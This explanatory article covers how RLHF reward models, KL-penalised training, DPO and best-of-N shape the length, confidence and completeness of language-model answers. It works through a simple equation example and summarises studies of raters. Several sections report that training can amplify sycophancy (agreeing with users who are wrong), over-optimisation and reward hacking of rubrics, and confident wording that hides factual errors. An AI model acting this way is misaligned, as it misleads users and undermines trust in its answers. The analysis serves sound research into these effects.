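# How preference-based reward modelling shapes the length, confidence and completeness of language model answers

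## How comparisons between answers train a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gain most of their knowledge during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue a passage but often fails to answer a question. Developers then train the model further in several ways, known together as post-training. One of the oldest of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

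Comparisons are useful because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody knows how to write down what makes an answer good. But people may choose an answer because it is long, sounds confident or settles the matter immediately, and those qualities don't always help the person who asked. A model trained on such choices could become wordy, overconfident and too quick to offer solutions.

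### One equation, four answers

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with 3x + 5 = 20. It could reply in any of these ways:

| Answer | Length | Expressed confidence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare answer: "x = 5" | Very short | Plain statement | Result without method |
| The worked solution: every step written out, then a check that 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 | Long | Plain statement | Result and method |
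| The hedged answer: "I think x is 5, but check it" | Short | Hedge | Result without method |
| The hint: "What could you do to both sides to remove the 5?" | Short | Makes no claim about x | A first step only |

Length is the number of words in an answer, or the number of tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds. A hedge such as "I think" lowers it, a strengthener such as "I'm certain" raises it, and a plain statement has neither. Neither length nor expressed confidence measures whether an answer is correct. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is correct. Hedging does not always improve calibration. A model that almost never gets an equation this easy wrong is better calibrated when it writes "x = 5" than when it writes "I think x is 5".

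Completeness is how much of the solution an answer gives at once. An answer is less complete if it offers only a question, a hint or a first step. Teachers often withhold the solution and guide the learner with questions and steps, a practice called scaffolding. By that standard, the hint may be the best of the four answers, but it may also be the most irritating one for a student who only wanted to check some homework.

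These features are hard to study separately because they overlap. The hint is both incomplete and short, and the hedge adds words. The worked solution is long, plain and complete, so a rater (a person who compares or scores answers for training or evaluation) who picks it over the hint could be responding to any of those features, or simply to a clear explanation. Researchers try to isolate a feature by using matched pairs, two answers edited to differ mainly in that feature. Even then, the separation is rarely perfect. For example, "I think x is 5" is less confident than "x is 5", but it is also two words longer.

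### From choices to scores

A model has to produce answers before anyone can compare them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives an example using the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about state governors, internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. A post-trained model answers in two sentences and stops. Models learn this basic habit of answering mostly through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers word by word.

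Next, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks one as better, which makes a preference pair. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and comparisons on 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. In the basic form of the method, the record of each comparison contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it.

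From these pairs developers fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model scores the worked solution at 1.5 and the hint at 0.5, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that a rater would choose the worked solution about 73 times in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

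Fitting penalises bad predictions. For each pair, the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss here is about 0.31 if the rater picked the worked solution and about 1.31 if the rater picked the hint. In the second case, training changes the two scores much more, moving them towards each other. Over thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the recorded choices.

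The training procedure does not specify which features of an answer should matter, so the reward model can use any feature that helps predict which answer was chosen. It can use clear steps, and it can also use length alone if the chosen answers tend to be longer.

How much of a conversation is scored also matters, particularly for the hint. Lambert explains that in the standard setup, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no effect on the next prompt. But a hint's benefit shows up in the student's next message. A thoughtful rater can imagine that message and give the hint credit for it, though the procedure does not require this. Developers can extend training over several turns so that later messages can count.

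### From scores to a changed model

The language model in training is the policy, seen as a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity that training tries to raise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

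The second term is the KL penalty, which uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy's probability distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the current policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The penalty is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and large if the policy has come to favour answers the starting model would hardly ever have written. The constant β sets how much the penalty counts against the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, while a smaller one lets it change more to increase reward.

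Developers want this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It learns from a limited set of pairs, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in that set. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of answer length in RLHF, suspect that much of the penalty's benefit comes from discouraging repetitive, degenerate text. The penalty does not specifically target wordiness. If the starting model already wrote long answers some of the time, the policy may be able to write them more often with only a small penalty.

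Two other methods use the same preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, again using the starting model as the reference point. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the candidates were the four answers above, and the reward model gave extra points for length, the student would get the worked solution.

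Developers can also use the winning answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA did this for one of its models, sampling several replies to each chat prompt from GLM-5, another developer's model, and using a reward model to select the best one for the training data. Researchers often compare a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF, but the first may not be a clean baseline, because a reward model may already have chosen its training examples.

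### Four places where a bias can enter

To find the source of long answers, Singhal and colleagues altered the preference data, the reward model and the optimisation separately. They also warned that their evaluation, in which other language models judged the outputs, might favour length as well. A bias towards length could therefore arise at any of these four points, and it is easy to attribute it to the wrong one.

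Raters are an obvious possible source of these preferences. A rater in a hurry may take the longer answer for the more thorough one, and a rater who already knows algebra learns nothing from a hint. Preferring the longer answer is sometimes sound judgement because, as Singhal and colleagues point out, it may really be more informative. The labels also don't always come from people hired to rate answers. Of the three datasets in their study, one used choices by human annotators, another used upvotes on a technical question site, and the third used pairs of replies that a language model had written, one deliberately better and one deliberately worse.

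The reward model can misjudge answers even when the raters do not. Suppose the raters chose between worked solutions purely by how clear the steps were. Writing out steps makes an answer longer, so length predicts their choices quite well and is much easier to detect than clarity. The reward model might then give a high score to a padded answer that the same raters would have rejected. More careful raters would not fix this, but adding pairs in which the padded answer loses might.

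The policy then writes many answers, and training reinforces the ones that score highest, including some that score highly by mistake. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. As a result, a bias too slight to notice in any one comparison can become obvious in the finished model.

Finally, developers evaluate the model to decide whether training has worked. If the judges share the raters' preference for longer answers, a wordier model wins and developers count its wordiness as progress. Evaluations also shape the next round of training, since developers try to improve their models' results on them. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the final stage of distillation (training one model to match others) targets chat quality, with LMArena-style evaluations given as an example. These are modelled on Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. A bias among Arena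 users could therefore reach a model even if the raters hired for training didn't share it.

### Other signals in current training

In 2022, the preference-based reward model described so far was close to being the only source of reward, but current recipes use several. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs a set of tests. With rubrics, a language model judges the answer against written criteria and combines the verdicts into a score. With AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between preference-based reward models, which apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Developers therefore combine different types of reward.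 *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, covers work in which a mix of verifiable and rubric rewards beat either one alone.

Each of these signals has its own biases. A checker that looks for the value 5 passes the bare answer, the worked solution and the hedged answer, but fails the hint. It therefore pushes the policy towards complete answers without using any human preferences. Because "I think x is 5" earns the same reward as "x = 5", the checker gives no incentive for or against calibrated wording. A rubric could favour the worked solution or the hint, depending on whether its author wrote "shows every step" or "lets the student find the answer". Rubrics are also proxies, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, and judges who follow one sometimes favour answers that judges without it rate worse overall. For AI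 feedback, the experiments in *ABC-Align* (2026) include an AI labeller that disagrees with humans mainly about the style of the answer, where a bias towards length or confidence would appear.

Developers also influence length directly, not only through raters' preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style and answer length among the things one might reward besides correctness. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the RLHF stage uses human preference data but adjusts the reward for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of good quality. The Nemotron 3.5 developers instead favoured length at an earlier stage, when they deleted every reasoning example shorter than 5,000 tokens from the data for supervised fine-tuning. This rule strongly favours length, though mainly in the reasoning a model does before it replies.

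Human comparisons are still used in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who do "preference selection", alongside post-training that aims at the values in a written constitution, but doesn't give the weight of either. NVIDIA's reports give more detail. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLHF as a separate stage, after training on verifiable rewards and software engineering, for instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the larger model, Super, learns by distillation from several specialist "teacher" models. The teacher trained mainly by RLHF supplies the signal for 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. That teacher's training combines newly collected preference data with rubric scores, practice in abstaining, and a small penalty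 on long reasoning.

A method's name is a poor guide to where its training signal came from. The direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), for example, uses pairs of answers sorted by correctness, not by anyone's preference. So if a chatbot answers 3x + 5 = 20 with a page of working, the cause may be the raters, the answer checker or a filter on the supervised data, and you can't tell which from the answer alone. Finding out requires changing one of these while holding the rest fixed, or at least comparing the same model just before and just after its preference stage.

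## Why a slight preference among raters can grow in training

Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer "x = 5" to "I think x is 5". A model that copied the spread of their opinions would still hedge in 40 answers out of 100. But RLHF trains a model to score well, and a model can score better by hedging less often. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training enlarges a preference in this way. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and tested no behaviour other than agreement. Their central theorem covers any feature of an answer that can be expressed as a number, so the algebra carries over to length, hedging and completeness. Applying their work to these features is still an inference, because the experimental results may not carry over.

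### A theorem about any feature

If the policy is free to give any probability to any answer, the problem of maximising average reward minus the KL penalty has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(k·r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of optimisation, which equals 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. A weak penalty therefore means a large k. Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength itself, so a β of 5 in their paper is a k of 5 here. Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training only changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give.

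Now let g be any feature of an answer, such as its number of tokens, or a label that is 1 for an unhedged answer and 0 for a hedged one. For a given prompt, Theorem 1 states that

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and Z is always positive. Training therefore raises the average of g exactly when the starting model's answers with higher g tend to have a higher exponentiated reward. The formula holds because the average of g under the new policy is the starting average of g × e^(k·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g leaves a fraction with denominator Z. Its numerator is the average of the product g × e^(k·r) minus the product of the two averages, which is the covariance. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the starting model and the reward model, so a developer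 could estimate it before training by sampling answers and scoring them.

When an answer either has or lacks a feature, training multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(k·r) among answers that have it and m₀ is the average among answers that don't. The shift in percentage points is small when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the feature, because there is little to reweight. Percentage points could therefore understate a change in how often a model gives hints. If a model gives a hint in 2% of its answers and training divides the odds by 7.6, the share falls by less than two percentage points, but hints go from one answer in 50 to about one in 370.

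When optimisation is weak, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, and the change in g is roughly k × Cov(g, r). For a yes-or-no feature, whether it becomes more or less common then depends only on whether answers with the feature have a higher average reward than answers without it. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. The gap predicts the direction of change less reliably when optimisation is strong, because exponentiation gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, and a few with exceptionally high rewards can reverse the direction.

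### Two examples with numbers

If 60% of raters prefer the unhedged version of an otherwise identical answer, a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores that version higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by e^(k × ln 1.5) = 1.5^k, where k is the weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the starting model. If the starting model hedges half the time, the odds start at 1 to 1. At k = 5 they rise to about 7.6 to 1, so 88% of answers are unhedged.

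Length works similarly. Suppose the starting model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and each extra token adds 0.004 to the reward. An answer 50 tokens longer than its rival then scores 0.2 higher and wins 55% of comparisons, a preference that few people would notice in their own choices. Reweighting the distribution in this way raises its mean by k × 0.004 × 50² tokens without changing its standard deviation. At k = 5, the average answer grows by 50 tokens, to 250.

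| Strength of optimisation, k | Unhedged answers | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 50% | 200 |
| 1 | 60% | 210 |
| 2 | 69% | 220 |
| 5 | 88% | 250 |
| 10 | 98% | 300 |

The shift in length depends on both the reward and the variance in length of the starting model's answers. With a standard deviation of 25 tokens, the same reward at k = 5 would add only 12.5 tokens.

At k = 1 the model reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this match requires both a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equal probability. If the starting model already left out the hedge 80% of the time, k = 5 would raise that to 97%. They also point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time.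 All of this can happen without any error in the reward model, and it is not always a fault. If the unhedged answer does serve readers better, a model that never hedges serves them best, and copying the 60–40 split would only preserve the raters' mistakes. The growth is harmful when the 60% reflects a taste for confident prose that doesn't help anyone.

Both examples assume that the feature varies independently of everything else that affects the reward. The second also assumes that the thousandth token adds as much reward as the tenth, but real rewards may level off as answers get longer. k means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying k by that constant, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The examples measure reward in log-odds, the natural unit of the Bradley-Terry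 model.

A k of 5 is modest. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) includes a series of runs with an online form of DPO in which β ranged from 0.1 down to 0.002, equivalent to k from 10 to 500. The weaker penalties generally led to higher "Gold" ratings, the study's stand-in for true quality, so developers may have a good reason to choose them.

However, training may stop well short of the formula's answer. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a small Qwen model at several values of β and measured how far it moved from its starting point. By the formula, the smallest β should have moved it furthest, but the model hardly moved at β = 0.0005, moved most at 0.002, and moved less again at 0.01. This happened because β also multiplies the gradient in DPO, so with a fixed learning rate a tiny β means tiny steps. This problem comes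 from DPO's loss function, but other methods also run for a limited time on models of limited capacity. The table's figures for large k therefore describe where training is heading, and a real run may not get there.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N needs no such idealisation. Keeping the highest-scoring of N answers changes the average of any feature by exactly

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

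where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, U^(N−1) gives more and more weight to answers near the top of the ranking, much as e^(k·r) does when k grows.

Best-of-N differs because it uses only the ranking. If the starting model hedges half the time and its answers are otherwise equal, the best of four contains a hedge only when all four do, which happens one time in 16. The share of unhedged answers therefore rises to 94%, whether the reward gap is 0.41 or 0.0001. In practice, answers differ in many other ways, and if those differences affect the reward much more than hedging does, hedging will seldom determine which answer is chosen. In KL-penalised training, the odds of an unhedged answer still grow by a factor of 1.5^k however much the answers vary otherwise, as long as that variation is unrelated to hedging.

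### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to raters by considering mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater picks the answer with the feature, then average these over all the pairs. This average equals the mean reward gap if a single score per answer can account for all the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. In that case, a positive average produces a positive gap, and weak optimisation makes the feature more common.

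Training does not always make a feature more common when raters choose it most of the time. For example, nine in ten unhedged answers might beat a hedged rival 60% of the time, while the tenth states an obvious falsehood as fact and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then pick the unhedged answer in 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, because the few answers that almost always lose lower the average more than the many narrow favourites raise it. Very weak optimisation would therefore make hedges slightly more common. Once the optimisation strength k passes about 0.1, hedges become less common instead, and at k = 5 the share of unhedged answers has risen from 50% to 87%. By then training has almost eliminated the obvious falsehoods but kept the other unhedged answers, so penalising confident mistakes severely does not guarantee that a model will keep its hedges elsewhere.

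Real preferences may not fit a single score. People might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Shapira and colleagues show that there is still a positive gap if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. In the 60% example, if every choice probability lies between 10% and 90%, a gap is guaranteed when that error is below about 3.6 percentage points. With a larger error, a gap is still possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

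### Agreement with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user, either a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies.

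On about 30–40% of prompts, agreeing with the user had a higher average score than correcting them. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so a single overall average would have hidden this minority.

Next, they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theorem is already proved, but the test adds evidence that a gap measured on artificially instructed replies can predict how another model's ordinary replies change. A version of that second model trained by RLHF was also more sycophantic than the original, though this comparison pools both kinds of prompt and so doesn't test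 the predicted direction. OpenAI blamed short-term preference signals for the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, an explanation consistent with the same mechanism.

In these experiments, the instruction to support the user may have changed the style of a reply as well as its verdict. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may favour assertive wording or fewer hedges, and that they did not control for length. Some of the reward they attributed to agreement could therefore have been for sounding sure. That possibility weakens the result about sycophancy, but it does not show how large a reward for confidence might be.

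### Subtracting the gap

If the problem is a gap in reward, one remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary result of RLHF while showing the unwanted behaviour no more often than the starting model did. The solution is ordinary RLHF with a fixed penalty on each answer that shows the behaviour:

penalty = (1/k) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

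In the hedging example, the penalty is ln 1.5, which equals the advantage created by the raters' bias, so the share of unhedged answers stays at 50%. A developer could also apply the same penalty to all prompts, which would keep the behaviour steady on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction that works, but they haven't trained a model with it. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

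A penalty that holds a feature at its starting rate needs a detector for that feature, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Telling a useful hint from an evasive reply is harder than counting tokens. The penalty also preserves any fault in the starting rate, so a model whose supervised examples were already too wordy would stay too wordy.

Fixing one feature can also disturb another. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a small Llama model with RLHF. Its answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, problems that did not occur without the penalty. This is consistent with the covariance theorem, since changing the reward changes its covariance with every feature of the answers, including those nobody was trying to change.

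### Length and information

The theorem takes the reward gap as an input, so it can't establish whether raters favour long or confident answers, which requires studies of raters. The size of the gap in a real reward model must also be measured, and even its direction varies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a reward model built on DeBERTa favours verbose answers to maths questions, while some state-of-the-art reward models penalise them.

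Measuring a gap doesn't reveal its cause either. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to another feature, how typical an answer's wording is. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct and found that raters gave the more typical text higher marks for helpfulness. This comes close to isolating a bias, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and typical wording may be easier to follow.

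This difficulty is greater with length, because longer answers often contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that judges respond mainly to the information and only indirectly to the length. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. An answer repeated three times, which added no new information, won less than half its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with unrelated detail lost too. But answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones, and ten public reward models scored the three kinds in the same order.

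This is good evidence that such judges don't simply count words, but weaker evidence that they reward useful information. Pasting an answer three times is an obvious fault, and subtler padding might go unnoticed. Entropy also rises with any unpredictable detail, whether or not the reader needs it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the question is whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose a reply of several hundred words, while people preferred a shorter one.

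Training with a reward model that ignores length and scores only information still makes answers longer if the starting model's longer answers contain more information, because length and reward then have a positive covariance. Raters' instructions can have the same effect. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that annotators are told to choose more informative answers, which are usually longer. In the worked example, a reward of 0.004 per token raises the average length from 200 tokens to 250, whether the extra 50 explain a difficult step or repeat an easy one. Researchers can distinguish these cases by using matched pairs that vary length and information separately.

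Even a perfect measure of information would leave out part of what makes an answer good. The hint about 3x + 5 = 20 gives the student almost no information about the value of x, so a reward for information alone would rank it below the worked solution, even if the raters had no preference for length or confidence.

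## What people prefer when they compare answers

Training can enlarge a small preference among raters, but only if the preference exists. Most of the direct evidence on confidence comes from two studies, published in 2023 and 2024. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their findings about people are less dated than their findings about models, which no longer describe current systems. Even so, many of today's raters have more expertise and stricter instructions.

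### What lowers a quality score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what people take into account when they give a text a single score for quality. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of paid online workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repetition and factual mistakes. Using separate groups matters because a checklist changes people's judgement. When the second group also scored quality, their scores followed the listed errors more closely than the first group's did.

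Hosking and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the first group's scores. Refusing to answer lowered them most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source material had a much smaller effect. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were so rare that the study was unlikely to detect any effect they had.

The small weight on factual errors doesn't prove that people care little about accuracy, because the people who scored quality may have failed to notice many of the mistakes. A false date is much harder to spot than a refusal. The workers who marked errors had agreement scores of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual mistakes, where 1 is perfect agreement. Whether raters overlook errors or don't care about them makes little difference to training, since the model isn't penalised for errors that raters miss.

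How raters treat refusals is a poor guide to how they treat hints, because a refusal is the extreme case of an incomplete answer, while a hint helps the reader make some progress. The study included no hints, but it included texts of many lengths, and scores rose with length until the longer texts became repetitive. This is a correlation across texts that also differed in many other ways.

### Assertive wording and missed mistakes

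In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models an extra instruction that the workers couldn't see. One version asked for a cautious, uncertain answer and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. (Two more varied the complexity of the language.) Separate groups again scored quality and marked errors, and a third group rated assertiveness. The instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models really made, so the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 texts themselves. This is how many texts each side marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

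| Hidden instruction | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest mistakes in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 texts spread over five conditions leave about 60 in each, and 24.6% of those is only about 14. The ranking in the last column could therefore be partly luck, but the gap between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large to be explained that way.

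The evidence that people prefer assertive text is weaker. Texts written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality scores, but models were told to answer "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", which calls for a worse answer as well as a less certain one. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals when they compared errors, but this doesn't remove milder evasions. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater could mark that answer down without being biased against hedging. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer mistakes.

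Across all the texts, rated assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction, since people may see a good answer as more assertive. That is quite likely, because the question asked workers how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and good answers are often persuasive.

The researchers' evidence that training on raters' preferences makes models more assertive is only suggestive. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores without that kind of reinforcement learning. But the two models came from different companies and also differed in size and training data, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

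### Plain statements beat both hedges and strengtheners

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured hedges and strengtheners in four preference datasets, which covered answers to questions, summaries, conversations with an assistant, and synthetic instructions whose labels may not have come from people. Hedges were rarer in the chosen texts than in the rejected ones (4.47% against 5.02%), and strengtheners were slightly rarer too (2.72% against 2.95%). This finding is more specific than the common summary that raters like confidence.

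Direct comparisons showed the same pattern. Raters chose plain statements 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, which declare certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bias is against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

The preference for plain statements over hedged ones is small. "9% more often" could mean that plain statements win about 52% of comparisons, if it is a ratio, or about 54.5%, if it is a difference in percentage points. Training could still amplify the preference. Under the idealised formula for KL-penalised training, with an optimisation strength of k = 5, a model that starts by hedging half its answers would leave 61% unhedged if the ratio reading is right, or 71% if the percentage-point reading is. This assumes that hedging is unrelated to everything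 else that affects the reward.

A reward model trained on these datasets showed a far larger gap. Zhou and colleagues gave an early public reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 5.9 between plain openings and hedges means that the plain opening should win more than 99 times in 100, far more often than the slim majority in the data. Training may have exaggerated the raters' preference, but the test may also have widened the gap, because the openings stopped before naming a city, unlike the full answers the reward model had learned to score. The order of the three scores is therefore more believable than the distances between them.

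The same order may explain why RLHF produces more strengtheners even though raters did not favour them. Most of the study's prompts asked models to express their certainty. GPT and Llama 2 models trained with RLHF responded with more strengtheners than hedges, whereas the versions without it used more hedges. A request to express certainty may discourage the plain statement, which has the highest reward, and a strengthener would then score better than a hedge.

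### How people act on confident wording

Zhou and colleagues also ran a trivia game in which an imaginary AI agent answered questions about obscure capital cities. Twenty-five people in the United States saw only the opening of each reply and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on it 89% of the time when the reply opened with a strengthener such as "I'm certain", 86% when it was a plain statement, and less than 10% when it was a hedge. Plain statements already sounded almost as certain as strengthened ones, which may be why strengtheners had no advantage in the preference data. Milder wording fell in between. People relied on "I believe it's" 64% of the time but on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, so grouping all hedges together hides large differences between them.

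People can prefer an answer without relying on it. They may like a hedged answer, for example, because it tells them to check. In another version of the game, new players answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. Marvin was wrong half the time, but when it hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

Marvin's misleading wording did more lasting harm when it was overconfident than when it was too cautious. In one group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded certain. Those players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, when the wording was reliable. In another group, five of the early answers were correct but hedged. Those players did worse at first, at 66%, but reached 98% in the later rounds. These figures probably overstate how well the average player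 did, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

### Whether a hedged answer deserves to lose

The preference datasets don't consist of matched pairs, so hedged texts could have lost for reasons other than the hedge, such as lower accuracy. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested were right 53% of the time when they used a strengthener and 32% of the time when they hedged. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, with hedged answers wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

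A rater who always knew the truth could pick a right answer over a wrong one and toss a coin when both were right or both were wrong. Given one hedged and one unhedged answer with those error rates, and assuming their errors were independent, this rater would choose the unhedged answer about 62% of the time. That is a bigger majority than the one in the preference data, and it involves no dislike of hedging. The figure is too high for real raters, who don't always know the truth, and two answers to the same question are often right or wrong together. But differences in accuracy could still account for the whole gap that Zhou and colleagues found.

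A model that learned to avoid hedges would lose a weak but useful sign that an answer may be wrong. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. In an earlier study, from 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that models expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of answers when they weren't asked to. The two studies' questions and methods differ too much to establish a trend.

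An experiment by *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) changed the wording more directly. Its 210 participants read the record of a puzzle task in which a helper gave instructions and a worker placed the pieces. They then judged the worker's latest message, and each participant saw only one style of message:

| Style of message | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
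|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| Described | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 36.4% |

Participants thought hedged messages were much less likely to be correct, and the hedges stopped them from accepting many wrong moves. They also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones, so the hedges did more than make them more suspicious overall. More descriptive messages without a hedge also helped, so hedging explains only part of the improvement over generic messages. In an exploratory condition, messages were hedged only when a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold. Participants in that condition accepted 50.2% of wrong moves, and their ability to tell right moves from wrong ones did not improve in the same way.

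The study measured judgements of correctness, not preferences. But if raters scored messages by how correct they seemed, they would score the wording that best protected people lowest.

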